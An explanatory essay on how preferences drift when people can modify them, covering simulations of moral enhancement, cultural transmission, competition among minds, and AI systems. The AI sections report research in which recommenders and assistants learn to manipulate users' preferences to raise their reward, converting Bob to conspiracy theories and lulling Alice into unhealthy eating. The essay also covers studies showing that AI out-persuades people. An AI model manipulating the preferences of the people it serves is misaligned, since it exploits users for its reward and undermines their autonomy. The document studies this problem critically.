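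Commitments are harder to make binding when the pill changes values. The player at midnight still wants to be rested the next day, whereas Gandhi after five pills sees nothing special about the 95 per cent limit and would like to set a new one at 90 per cent by the same method. The threat to his possessions works only if he still cares about them, and the oath works only if he still cares about keeping his word. A drug that reduced his attachment to promises would weaken the commitment as well as the value it protected. He would do better to rely on something the drug doesn't affect, or on a friend who hasn't taken it.

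He also has to set the limit at the right number of pills. If his later behaviour depended on a threshold that he had already passed after three pills, a limit of five would be too high, and only the commitment would stop him from taking more. If the fourth pill would have made him wiser, a limit of three would prevent him from finding out.

Even a perfectly placed limit addresses only self-reinforcement. The Steve who took a single pill stopped where he had promised to, but he still lost his anger about poverty and did not want it back. He would have needed a time limit, like the one Suber suggested for machines, to return him to his old self after a year whether or not he then wanted that. His old self could then look at how little he had given to the poor that year and decide whether to take the pill again.

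## What happens when a whole population can choose its preferences?

If everyone can take drugs that change what they want, people will copy those who seem to be doing well, raise their children with new preferences, and compete for work and status. Any of these could spread a preference through a society, even if nobody goes through a personal loop like Steve's.

No population has been able to choose its preferences yet, so most research on the question consists of models and thought experiments. Their conclusions differ widely, partly because their assumptions differ about selection pressure, meaning how much people's preferences affect their chances of surviving, prospering or having children.

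### Caring about oneself and others

Psychologists use the term "social value orientation" for how much someone cares about benefits to himself and to other people. An individualist cares only about what he gets. A prosocial person cares as much about what others get as about what he gets, and a competitive person wants to gain while others lose. In experiments, most people fall between individualist and prosocial, and a few are competitive.

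Sandberg and Fabiano (2017), in *Modeling the Social Dynamics of Moral Enhancement*, asked what would happen if people could change these orientations at will. They simulated a population of agents, simple programs that stand for people. Each agent has a mixture of orientations, and its satisfaction with an outcome is:

satisfaction = S × (w·α) + O × (w·β)

S is the benefit to the agent and O is the benefit to the other player. The list w gives the weight of each orientation in the agent's mixture. The lists α and β give how much an agent with each pure orientation values its own benefit and the other player's. Multiplying each weight in w by the matching number in α and adding the results gives w·α, the agent's overall concern for itself. The same calculation with β gives w·β, its overall concern for the other player.

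The table shows six pure orientations. Sandberg and Fabiano give the numbers for the altruist and the prosocial agent, and the rest are illustrative.

| Orientation | Concern for own benefit | Concern for other's benefit | Satisfaction if both gain 10 | Satisfaction if both lose 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 0 | 1 | 10 | −10 |
| Prosocial | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | −10 |
| Individualist | 1 | 0 | 10 | −10 |
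| Competitive | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Martyr | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Sadomasochist | −0.5 | −0.5 | −10 | 10 |

The simulation also records each agent's "vitality", the total benefit the agent receives, whether or not the agent wants it. A sadomasochist is very satisfied when he and his partner each lose 10, but he has low vitality.

### How the agents change

A standard run had 100 agents and lasted 5,000 rounds, or epochs. In each epoch, every agent played ten two-player games against randomly chosen partners. In the basic version, each player had two actions and the computer drew the benefits at random. The agents knew each other's preferences and played a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could expect more satisfaction by changing strategy alone.

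After each epoch, agents compared themselves with others and moved part of the way towards the more successful ones:

new w = (1 − r) × old w + r × other agent's w

The number r is the imitation rate. If r is 0.1, an agent with a weight of 0.2 on the prosocial orientation moves to 0.26 when it copies an agent with a weight of 0.8. A weighting also had a 1 per cent chance of changing at random, to represent accidents and bold experiments.

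Sandberg and Fabiano tried two definitions of success. Agents copied either whoever was most satisfied by his own standards or whoever had done best by the imitator's standards. The second definition resembles the rule that people should judge a change by their present values. The results were indistinguishable, and Sandberg and Fabiano suggest this was because most agents had fairly similar orientations, so they usually copied the same agents under both definitions, and copying then made them more alike. In this simulation, at least, judging each small change by present values did not change where the population ended up.

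### Two stable societies

When poverty had no consequences, populations of agents that began with random orientations settled into being either broadly prosocial or sadomasochistic. The sadomasochistic agents wanted both themselves and others to do badly.

Both states last because everyone can get what they want at once. Two competitive agents can't, since each wants the other to lose. Two martyrs have a similar problem, because each wants to suffer for the other's benefit. Competitors and martyrs therefore tend to be less satisfied, and other agents stop copying them.

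The sadomasochistic society is an extreme case of Ord's "desired dystopia", since its members are highly satisfied with it.

Sandberg and Fabiano then added a poverty threshold that replaced the agents with the lowest vitality by agents of typical human orientation. When it replaced the bottom 5 per cent, the sadomasochistic state almost always broke down, probably because agents who succeed in harming themselves become poor. Higher thresholds made the prosocial state even more secure. With a threshold near 1 per cent, the population remained a fluctuating mixture of prosocial and sadistic agents, even when it started from typical human orientations.

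That last result is worrying because poverty kills relatively few people in rich countries. Sandberg and Fabiano think the realistic threshold is below 5 per cent and quite possibly below 1 per cent.

The threshold seems to help by removing the poorest agents, and not only by replacing them with ordinary humans, who would pull the population back much as shared biology does. The results were very similar when random copies of existing agents replaced the poorest, although orientations varied more. Sandberg and Fabiano think that ordinary human replacements are a better model of drugs, which people can stop taking, and that random copies may be closer to embryo selection or genetic engineering.

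The range of available changes also mattered a great deal. If agents could alter only how individualistic or prosocial they were, the prosocial state was fairly secure even with a very low threshold. Whom the agents copied mattered much less. When they were more likely to copy celebrities, a celebrity with unusual values could temporarily shift much of the population towards those values.

A high imitation rate left the population with only a few orientations, which changed in sudden steps. Sandberg and Fabiano compare such "moral monocultures" to biological ones. A population of nearly identical co-operators can work together very well, but it has no tougher minority to resist outsiders who cheat.

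### Less satisfied after copying the satisfied

The outcome was less stable when the agents played the prisoner's dilemma. An invented example shows why. Suppose both players get 3 if they co-operate and 1 if they both cheat. If only one cheats, he gets 5 and the other gets 0. With the weights in the earlier table, a prosocial player always prefers to co-operate and an individualist always prefers to cheat. Their satisfaction is:

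| Player | Against a prosocial player | Against an individualist |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | 3 | 2.5 |
| Individualist | 5 | 1 |

In a prosocial society, a lone individualist has a satisfaction score of 5 while everyone else scores 3, so others copy him. In an individualist society, a lone prosocial player gets nothing for himself but scores 2.5 because he is pleased that his partner got 5. The individualists score 1, so they copy him. If people copy whoever is more satisfied, the society settles at about 43 per cent prosocial, and both types average about 2.7. For a society that was entirely prosocial at the start, this is a drop from an average of 3.

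Sandberg and Fabiano's simulation was more erratic than this. The population switched between long periods of co-operation and long periods of cheating. Often the agents' orientations shifted slowly for some time, and then behaviour changed quickly once there were enough co-operators.

Satisfaction sometimes fell during a change to co-operation, even though the agents were receiving more, because their preferences suited the society of cheats they were used to. Suppose each agent's satisfaction is half its own benefit minus all of the other agent's. If both cheat, each receives 1 and its satisfaction is −0.5. If both co-operate, each receives 3 and its satisfaction is −1.5. Co-operation has tripled what they receive but made them less satisfied, so they might well vote to go back.

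The example also shows that selection does not always favour kindness. In the settled society, the prosocial players and the individualists are equally satisfied, but the prosocial players receive about 1.3 on average and the individualists about 2.7. A poverty threshold that removed the poorest players would mostly remove the prosocial ones, because it protects good preferences only where they make people richer.

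### Choosing with more foresight

These agents were all short-sighted imitators, but Sandberg and Fabiano also considered a single agent who imagines having different preferences, predicts how he would then behave, and judges the results by his current preferences. In a society of typical humans, an individualist would get more for himself by becoming more prosocial, because he would take part in more mutually beneficial arrangements. An altruist would also do better by his own standards if he gave some weight to his own interests, while a prosocial agent would have no reason to change.

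Foresight did not always lead to a stable choice. Among agents with random orientations, an individualist should become an altruist, but once he is an altruist, he should become an individualist again. He could switch back and forth indefinitely, making a sensible decision each time.

The calculation assumes that everyone else stays the same. If everyone chooses at once, each person has to predict what others will want before working out what they should want, and Sandberg and Fabiano expect that to be very hard.

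The simulation is a poor basis for forecasting any real society. Its agents have no memory or reputations, so cheating can't lose them friends, and they have no courts or families. They will adopt any orientation that seems to work, whereas research that Sandberg and Fabiano cite suggests that people are reluctant to change traits they consider fundamental, such as kindness and empathy. That reluctance might keep a human population far from the sadomasochistic state. The model is more useful as a warning that satisfaction can be a misleading guide when people can change what satisfies them.

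### Co-operation within groups and between them

The simulated agents all belong to one society, so the model leaves out Fabiano's worry that closer co-operation within groups could worsen conflict between groups. He thinks the most dangerous failures of co-operation are between countries rather than between neighbours.

Psychologists use the term "parochialism" for the preference for co-operating with one's own group. Groups encourage members to co-operate by stressing common goals, praising sacrifice, punishing those who don't contribute and influencing how members see their rivals. Fabiano cites the psychologist Gary Bornstein, who observed that these methods also escalate conflict with other groups.

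The connection between co-operation and parochialism may be very old. The economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis modelled the evolution of co-operation using estimates of group size and food sharing in the Palaeolithic. In their model, groups were at a disadvantage if their members co-operated without favouring their own, or were merely hostile to outsiders. The successful groups had members who helped one another and would risk their lives fighting outsiders. Fabiano concludes that people are unlikely to have evolved a separate brain system for co-operation that a drug could strengthen without also strengthening parochialism.

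A drug could target parochialism instead, but Fabiano expects that to go wrong too. Today, the people who care least about group membership are mostly individualists, who ignore groups because they care only about themselves. People who co-operate with everyone alike are rare. A drug that made group membership irrelevant might therefore make people selfish.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a pattern among existing people doesn't show what a drug would do to any one of them. Someone can stop favouring their own group by caring less about its members or more about everyone else. People who do the latter may be rare only because evolution and upbringing seldom produce them.

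Even if a drug could produce universal co-operators, they might not survive contact with other groups. Sandberg and Fabiano point out that, on Bowles and Gintis's model, they would lose every time they met parochial co-operators. That model describes small bands without treaties, police or large-scale trade, whereas modern governments often keep agreements with countries their citizens dislike because breaking them would harm their own interests. Still, a single country that gave its people the forgiveness drug would take a much greater risk than if the whole world did so.

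### What parents pass on

People get many of their preferences as children, before they could choose a drug. The economists Bisin and Verdier (2001), in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, modelled how this shapes a population. Suppose there are two traits, A and B, such as being forgiving and being vengeful. Each child has one parent. The parent may succeed in passing on the trait directly. If not, the child picks up the trait of a randomly chosen adult. The share of people with trait A then changes as follows:

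q′ = q(1 − q)(dA − dB)

Here q is the share of people with trait A, and q′ is the rate at which that share changes. The probability that parents pass on their own trait directly is dA for parents with A and dB for parents with B.

The equation comes from counting the children who differ from their parents. A share q(1 − q)(1 − dB) of all children have a B parent but pick up A from someone else. A share q(1 − q)(1 − dA) have an A parent but pick up B. Subtracting the second from the first gives the equation.

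If dA and dB never change, the trait with the higher value eventually takes over. For example, if dA is 0.6 and dB is 0.5, trait A would grow from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent in about 92 generations.

Bisin and Verdier show that both traits can survive if parents decide how hard to try to pass on their own. They assume that parents love their children but judge their children's lives by the parents' own preferences, so they want their children to be like them. Parents in a large majority make less effort, because their children will probably pick up the majority trait from neighbours and teachers. Parents in a small minority have to try much harder, and their extra effort keeps both traits in the population, whatever the starting mixture.

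In the simplest version, described in Bisin and Verdier (2023), *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission*, a review of the research since then, the final share of trait A is:

q* = ΔVA ÷ (ΔVA + ΔVB)

ΔVA is how much parents with trait A would mind having a child with trait B, and ΔVB is how much parents with B would mind having a child with A. Suppose these are 0.6 and 0.2. Trait A then settles at 75 per cent of the population because parents with A are less tolerant of having children who differ from them, not because A is better or makes people richer.

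Diversity can still disappear in several ways. For example, parents may need the community's help to pass on a trait. In one of Bisin and Verdier's examples, direct teaching works only if the child also meets a role model who shares the parent's trait, so teaching by parents in a small minority usually fails. The trait then dies out if its share of the population starts below a threshold and takes over if it starts above. With the same numbers as before, the threshold for trait A would be 25 per cent.

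Centrists may disappear while both extremes survive. The 2023 review describes a model by Wu and Zhang with left-wing, right-wing and centrist parents. If people at each extreme mind the opposite extreme at least twice as much as they mind the centre, they work so hard to keep their children from changing sides that the centrists gradually vanish.

Direct modification could greatly change these results by making traits easier to pass on. Suppose forgiving parents used embryo selection or a drug to ensure that their children were forgiving, so that dA was 1, while vengeful parents refused the technology and dB stayed at 0.5. The forgiving share could then rise from 1 to 99 per cent in about 18 generations instead of 92. If both groups used a perfect technology, dA − dB would be zero, and each trait would keep its existing share. That would preserve diversity but also come close to value lock-in.

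The model's assumption that parents want children like themselves doesn't fit the forgiving family, whose members want each generation to go a little further. A newer model in the review allows for this. In it, parents who expect friends to pull their children towards the average may aim beyond their own position to compensate. Under some conditions, this drives groups further apart in every generation, without end.

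### Competition and the loss of what people value

Bisin and Verdier's minorities survive by trying harder to pass on their traits, but they might not survive if their trait made them much less productive. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) argues that competition between highly advanced minds could remove nearly everything that makes life worth living, even as those minds became more complex and capable. He doesn't predict this, but uses the possibility to challenge the belief that evolution will keep leading somewhere good because it has led to consciousness, science and art.

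In the first of his two scenarios, people upload their minds and make many copies. They can then split their mental abilities into modules and connect these to modules from other minds. An upload might stop doing its own arithmetic and hire a specialist module instead. It could then hire others to put its thoughts into words, examine its goals and run its life. Uploads that preferred to do these things themselves would gradually lose out to more efficient competitors. The result could be a rich and extremely intelligent economy with no conscious beings to enjoy the wealth.

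In the second scenario, minds remain conscious but have no interest in pleasure. People enjoy jokes, music, sport, friendship and love because those who enjoyed them did well in the past. In future, the most successful workers might be those who wanted only to do repetitive work without a break, and selection would then favour that preference.

Bostrom considers several reasons why this might not happen. Human-sized minds could be efficient, because a module for mathematics may work only with a language module designed to fit it. Play and art might also survive as advertisements. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is healthy enough to grow it, and a person who writes good poetry may be showing off a good brain. Bostrom doubts that this would be enough, because uploads would not need to attract mates in order to reproduce, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would learn about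 it more easily than from a poem. Some costly displays, such as destroying one's own property to show that one is rich, are also worthless in themselves.

People who valued leisure might try to protect it by spending their own money. Bostrom gives three reasons this could fail. More productive rivals might rob them or influence the law in their own favour. The people who valued leisure, or their children, might gradually change their preferences. And many people might want lives of leisure to exist in the distant future, but each might leave it to others to pay for them.

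### A single co-ordinating power

Bostrom proposes changing what competition rewards. A government could tax minds that outsourced their thinking and subsidise those that kept human pleasures. But a single country that did this would become less productive than its rivals, and competition between countries would undo the policy. He concludes that only a "singleton" could control evolution for long, meaning a world order with a single top-level decision-making power that can settle its internal conflicts and has no outside competitors. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, an alliance or a widely shared moral code that included ways to enforce it.

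The argument depends on how strong competition would be. Some of the richest countries have long holidays and generous welfare states, so a society can give up some output for other goods without quickly falling behind. Bostrom can reply that humans reproduce slowly, whereas among minds that could copy themselves in a day, any inefficiency would soon become a competitive disadvantage.

Less efficient minds might also survive in other ways. Bostrom points out that people who value leisure could ally with more productive groups, and that advanced minds might be able to bind themselves permanently to such agreements. Some of those who value leisure could then end up on the winning side of a conflict with their way of life secure. Bostrom still prefers to create a singleton directly, because a war would be wasteful and dangerous, but his example weakens the claim that efficient minds must replace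 less efficient ones.

The most serious objection is that a singleton might create a permanent, worldwide oppressive regime, a risk Bostrom acknowledges. Today, a country with bad values has neighbours that can criticise it, take in its refugees or outperform it, but a singleton would have none. Its founders would also have to decide which activities were worth protecting, and if their values had already drifted, they might protect the wrong ones. Bostrom suggests that colonists sent to distant stars could have a built-in desire to obey the singleton's basic laws and to pass that desire on. This could keep the system stable for millions of years, but only by fixing some values in advance.

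### The enhanced rat race

Competition can also push people into changes that they would rather nobody made. *Enhancement and Obsolescence* (Sparrow, 2015) describes a society where enhancements improve as quickly as mobile phones do. If people can't replace their old enhancements, slightly younger people will soon outperform each group of young adults. Someone who now has twenty or thirty years near her peak relative to other people might have only two or three. She would have to work very hard in her early twenties to prepare for decades of being out of date.

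Sparrow calls this an "enhanced rat race". It depends on three conditions. Progress must be fast, since people already tolerate being gradually overtaken by the young. The enhancements must be hard to update, as changes to embryos would be, and perhaps brain implants that work only if a child's brain develops around them. And the enhancements must affect people's chances of getting jobs, status or other things that not everyone can have.

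People might enter this race even if none of them wanted it. Each person is better off with an enhancement, whatever others do, even though everyone might be better off if the enhancement didn't exist. Sparrow therefore thinks that a majority could be justified in restricting some enhancements for everybody. He thinks this is possible because governments already decide which research to fund and require surgeons and doctors to have licences.

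Sparrow is mostly concerned with abilities, but preferences could make such a race much harder to leave. Imagine a drug that makes people love their work more than their friends, families or free time. In an office that promotes whoever works longest, the first person to take it will get ahead. The others then take it to keep up, and everyone ends up working late without gaining an advantage.

In an ordinary rat race, tired people want it to stop and might vote for shorter hours. People who had taken this drug would no longer want to leave work, so the majority that Sparrow relies on to restrict the drug might exist only before most people had taken it.

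Sparrow doubts that drugs that made people more generous would solve the problem, partly because generous people could be at a disadvantage until nearly everyone had taken the drugs. Moral enhancements might also become obsolete. People with the newest ones might avoid working with those whose morals were a few years out of date, for reasons similar to why an adult can't enjoy a game of bridge with a small child who can't follow it.

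### Would abundance remove the pressure?

A society rich enough to support everyone would have much less selection by poverty. Whether this is good depends on what poverty had been selecting for. Sandberg and Fabiano's sadomasochists usually failed to take over only when the simulation removed the poorest agents. It removed a fixed percentage, so some agents disappeared even if all were rich. In a real society with plenty of food and housing for everyone, people who wanted to be poor and miserable could survive and spread their preferences, much as Hanson thinks harmful norms already do in modern cultures.

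Bostrom's workers who never rest win when survival depends on output. Abundance would let other people keep their hobbies, but he argues that the present abundance may be temporary. Average incomes have risen because economies have grown faster than populations. Populations have grown slowly because pregnancy and childhood take time and many people want few children, but both of these conditions could change. The Hutterites, a religious group that rejects birth control, have had about nine children per woman. Over enough generations, selection could favour people with a stronger desire for large families.

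Uploads could make this happen almost at once. Suppose a population of uploads doubled every ten days while the economy doubled every year. After a year, there would be almost a hundred billion times as many uploads, sharing an economy only twice as large. No welfare system could support them. Settling other planets would not help for long, because even expanding at the speed of light would add resources far more slowly than unlimited copying would add minds.

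Some of the other results don't depend on poverty. Bisin and Verdier's two traits survive together because of what parents want for their children, and can do so even if people with one trait have somewhat more children. Sparrow's rat race could continue among people who had everything they needed, since wealth can't give everyone the top job or the highest status. He notes that competition for status has remained strong in rich countries despite decades of technological progress.

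Lasting abundance would require limits on reproduction, at least for minds that can copy themselves. People who wanted many copies would have a reason to oppose those limits, and their copies could share that preference. If copies could vote, the limits would have to be in place before the people most eager to copy themselves, together with their copies, became a majority.

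## What do AI systems add to these feedback loops?

An AI system that serves people's preferences also helps form them. A video service learns what a viewer likes from her clicks, and the videos it shows her affect what she will like next month. Steve's pills changed him only when he decided to take one, but an AI system can influence someone every time she uses it and adjust to how she responds.

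*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) illustrates the problem with a woman called Alice. She has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant has to choose which request to follow. If its developers had trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it might have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than urging her to eat well. She would then eat badly and be content, which would have horrified her when she made the first request.

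Alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on people's preferences, usually treats those preferences as fixed. Alice's assistant could be well aligned with her at every moment and still lead her to develop preferences she never wanted to have.

### Steering by a weather-vane

Suppose a self-driving car has a weather vane on its bonnet and drives wherever the vane points. The car's movement creates wind, so the vane responds partly to the weather and partly to the car. At walking pace, the weather mostly determines the route, but at motorway speed most of the wind on the vane comes from the car, so the vane mostly points where the car was already going.

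If a society's AI systems did whatever people wanted while also changing what people wanted, its values might settle, move to an extreme, swing back and forth, or wander without returning to where they began. In the earlier illustration of drift, AI could change both the size of each generation's step and the strength of the pull that limits the drift.

Even a well-designed, helpful AI system could have these effects. It might give people new powers faster than they could work out how to use them well. It might speed up research on drugs and brain implants, and so bring forward the other routes to direct modification. It might also find weak spots in human judgement by accident. Engineers can fool image-recognition programs with "adversarial examples", pictures altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but the program mistakes a panda for a gibbon. Human values may have similar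 flaws. A system that searched millions of possibilities for whatever someone would find most appealing or convincing could easily turn up a game she couldn't stop playing, or a moral argument that was wrong but nearly irresistible.

People have some defence against this, because they can check their quick reactions by thinking slowly. Someone who feels swept away by an argument can put it aside for a week and talk to friends. But people often use slow thinking to justify what they already wanted to believe, and cults recruit plenty of people who are capable of it.

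Optimists reply that a highly intelligent system would foresee all this. If its designers had made it care about what people want, it would try to stop people's values from drifting into nonsense. At the very least, it could cure some diseases, prevent anyone from building a more dangerous system, and switch itself off.

Foresight would help an AI system, but its developers would still have to decide in advance whose wishes it should follow. Suppose it serves the forgiving family and can predict what the twentieth generation will be like. The woman may well refuse the drug if the system warns her before her first dose, but the tenth generation will probably be pleased by the same prediction. Stopping them would impose their ancestor's values on them, while helping them would complete a change that she would have rejected.

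### How training can reward changing people

Carroll and colleagues studied that decision mathematically. AI researchers often describe a system's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states of the world, the actions available, the way actions change the world, and a reward function that scores the results. The reward function normally stays the same throughout. Carroll and colleagues allow it to change in what they call a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP. This has five elements:

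- S, the possible states of the world.
- Θ, the person's possible cognitive states, which include her preferences, beliefs and moods.
- A, the actions the system can take.
- T, the probability of each next state of both the world and the person, given their present states and the system's action.
- R_θ, a scoring rule for each cognitive state θ, so that different versions of the person can score the same event differently.

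In one example, an AI system can either show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further exposure at +100. The original Bob would score doing nothing at 0. If the system does nothing after Bob has converted, he returns to his old outlook.

The table shows the total score if the system shows him conspiracy theories at every step.

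| Steps | Judged by the original Bob | Judged by Bob as he is at each step | Judged by the converted Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | −200 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | −300 | 100 | 300 |
| 10 | −1,000 | 800 | 1,000 |

A system that maximises the scores in the middle column will convert Bob to conspiracy theories whenever it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues think many recommender systems work roughly like this, because they count clicks as they happen and a click reflects what the user wants at that moment. The original Bob would never want to see conspiracy theories and the converted Bob always would, so no policy is best by both their standards, a case Carroll and colleagues call "normatively ambiguous".

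They also prove a more general result about systems that maximise these moment-by-moment scores. It applies when a person has two possible outlooks, only one kind of action can change the first into the second, and she can't change back. The system will then make the change, if it plans far enough ahead, whenever:

average score after the change > best average score without the change

The difference may be tiny as long as it is above zero, because the system loses points only once, when it changes her, and gains them indefinitely afterwards. If changing a viewer loses the system 100 points and then earns it one extra point a day, it makes up the loss after a hundred days. The assumption that she can't change back can be relaxed, because a motivationally irreversible change, which she could undo but wouldn't want to, would have much the same effect.

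Making the system short-sighted would remove this incentive but could create others. A misleading headline gets an immediate click but reduces the reader's trust in the site over time. A system that looks only one step ahead will choose the headline every time, while one that plans further ahead will account for the lost trust. YouTube experimented with longer-term planning partly to discourage such clickbait.

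The system's behavior in Bob's example seems obviously wrong mostly because of the story, not the numbers. The same table could describe a boy who hates his first piano lesson and then comes to love playing, and most parents would think that a good reason to continue the lessons. Carroll and colleagues point out that the mathematical structure may not be enough to show which kind of influence is acceptable.

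### Eight answers about whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that developers could give a system. The objectives differ in whose preferences the system should serve.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | Does it permit unwanted influence? | Is it too cautious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Yes, often | No |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Yes, because earlier objections don't count | No |
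| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Sometimes, and it tends to lock in her first preferences | It can block good changes |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the system | Sometimes | It gives up on improving her preferences beyond that |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | No | Yes, often it can only do nothing |
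| Myopic reward | Her present ones, looking one step ahead | Sometimes, as with clickbait | It handles long tasks badly |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has chosen as correct | Sometimes, and much depends on the choice | No |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have | Only influence that all of them accept | Yes, often it can only do nothing |

A system that serves a user's initial preferences may be unsafe, even though it would seem to gain nothing by altering them. If the user were already a conspiracy theorist when he first used the system, it would keep him one, and if he later recovered, it would convert him back.

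A system can change a person's preferences even by faithfully serving them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example of Parfit's about a man called Derek, whose great ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to write. Once he lives as a poet he hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because of an ambition he no longer has.

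Two of the objectives depend on knowing how a person's preferences would have developed without the system, which becomes very hard to work out once AI is part of everything they do.

The last objective in the table, ParetoUD, is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. UD stands for "unambiguous desirability". A policy has this property if, for every cognitive state the person could reach:

expected score with the system ≥ expected score if the system does nothing

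The system must choose a passing policy for which no other passing policy is better by one set of preferences and at least as good by all the others. This protects every possible version of the person. In Bob's case, though, only doing nothing passes. The forgiveness drug might fail too, since one of the woman's possible selves would object to it.

A single counterexample proves that an objective can fail, so the paper shows that all eight objectives have serious faults in some situations. It does not prove that every possible objective must fail, and Carroll and colleagues conclude only that a straightforward solution may not exist. They point out that people often manage to help friends whose preferences are changing, even without a general theory.

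The connection to real products is looser. In the usual method of training chatbots, people compare answers and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. With several simplifications, Carroll and colleagues think this resembles the final-reward objective, because people judge an answer after it could have influenced them, which may encourage flattery. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system knows every preference a person might come to have. No real system does, and that would only make the problem harder.

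In Carroll and colleagues' model, Bob can score conspiracy theories but has no direct way to score becoming a man who enjoys them. This omission matters a great deal for preference drift because higher-order desires are about this kind of change, and Steve took his first pill because of one. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a fuller model should let people evaluate changes in their own preferences.

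### How persuasive are AI systems?

Some people will use AI to change others' values on purpose, and they may have an advantage over anyone trying to stop them. Persuasion is fairly easy to measure, because a campaigner can check whether the target now agrees. A system that protects people from manipulation has to distinguish it from useful information, and there is no agreed test for this. Blocking all contact with outsiders would also block the arguments that help people improve their values. People who are unsure what they value may be especially vulnerable, since a rival with one simple goal has much less to protect from manipulation.

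In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 19 canvassers from a British firm after their AI had out-persuaded ordinary people and elite competitive debaters. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations each in their careers. They shifted people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI shifted attitudes by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did, with a plausible range of 4.3 to 7.5.

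The AI was also better than the canvassers at persuading people to donate to charity. The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 percentage points over a control group, while the AI's effect was plausibly between 16.6 and 26.0 points. People rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques the researchers asked about, including emotional appeals and information about what a donation would achieve.

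The canvassers normally rely on their voices and faces, so typing may have put them at a disadvantage. Nineteen people from one firm are also a small sample of the profession. Still, much of ordinary life now takes place in text, and a company can run millions of AI conversations at once.

An earlier experiment suggests that AI can shift people's opinions even when they aren't arguing with it. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked people to write about whether social media is good for society, with help from a language model that favoured one side. Those who used it wrote more in favour of that side, and their own opinions also moved towards it. In online debates run by Salvi and colleagues (2025), GPT-4 was given basic facts about its opponents, such as their age and politics. When GPT-4 and a human debater were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was the more persuasive one 64.4 per cent of the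 time.

Some of these effects last for weeks or months. Costello and colleagues (2024) had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. The effect on political opinions faded faster in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), with roughly 40 per cent remaining after a month. An effect that fades by more than half in a month can still accumulate and contribute to drift if the conversations happen every day.

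AI influence can be beneficial. In Costello and colleagues' study, the AI mostly gave people facts about the conspiracy theories they believed, which left them better informed. But in the 2025 study, the methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate.

### Experiments with news feeds

Recommender systems have influenced far more people, for much longer, than chatbots have. The experiments on them have given mixed results.

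In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to study over 40,000 Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 American election. They replaced the usual feed for some users with one that showed the newest posts first. After three months, these users had spent much less time on the platforms, but their political opinions and feelings about the other party had not measurably changed.

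Piccardi and colleagues (2024) changed the content of the feed more precisely, using a browser extension that reordered posts on X, formerly Twitter, for 1,256 people during the 2024 election campaign. Some participants saw fewer posts expressing hostility towards political opponents, and others saw more. Over about ten days, this changed their warmth towards the other party by around 2 points on a 100-point scale.

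The experiment most relevant to irreversibility is *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). They randomly assigned about 5,000 American users to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm became more conservative on several political questions, but those who switched the algorithm off did not become less conservative. One likely reason is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off.

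This is a mild example of an influence that outlasts its cause. It may also help explain why Guess and colleagues found so little effect, since their users had been on the algorithmic feed for years before the experiment removed it. But X's users could have unfollowed the activists with a few clicks, and nobody tested whether they liked the change, had stopped noticing it, or had never thought about it.

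*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) notes that reviews of research on recommender systems and "echo chambers" have not yet reached a firm conclusion. An experiment that lasts weeks and changes one platform may miss effects that take years. Equally, most people's politics may depend much more on their families, friends and circumstances than on their feeds.

### Opinions are easier to change than values

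Nearly all of these experiments measured opinions, feelings about a group, or a single decision. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, provide a useful way to see how much this leaves out. They divide preferences into four layers:

- Short-term wants, such as a craving for comfort or entertainment.
- Instrumental goals, which people pursue as a way to get something else.
- Identity, which covers lasting commitments and a person's sense of who she is.
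- Values, such as security, achievement and kindness, which guide choices in many parts of life.

Misleading headlines exploit the first layer. A conversation about how a charity spends its money probably affects the second layer, since it can change a donor's beliefs without changing what she cares about.

None of the experiments here shows that AI has changed people's values in the demanding sense of giving them new standards for judging their other desires. A direct test would randomly assign people to use a particular assistant for a year or more, measure what they value most before and after, and check again several months after they stopped using it. The study would have to be large because surveys of values are noisy.

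Changes in the upper layers could still gradually change the lower ones. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people often come to value something more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak or uncertain, and that repeated actions can become commitments. A lonely man might start using an AI companion for comfort in the evenings, arrange his week around it, and eventually think of himself as someone who doesn't need other people, even though no single conversation argued for that view.

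Kanwal and Tran conclude that developers should consider how a person's preferences develop over time, not only whether a system satisfies them. They call this "constructive alignment" and treat it as a problem of control. In their view, a system should help keep changes in a person's values coherent, based on good information, acceptable to her on reflection and free from manipulation, and it should leave her able to act when she is uncertain. Ammann takes a similar view in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, arguing that AI should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones.

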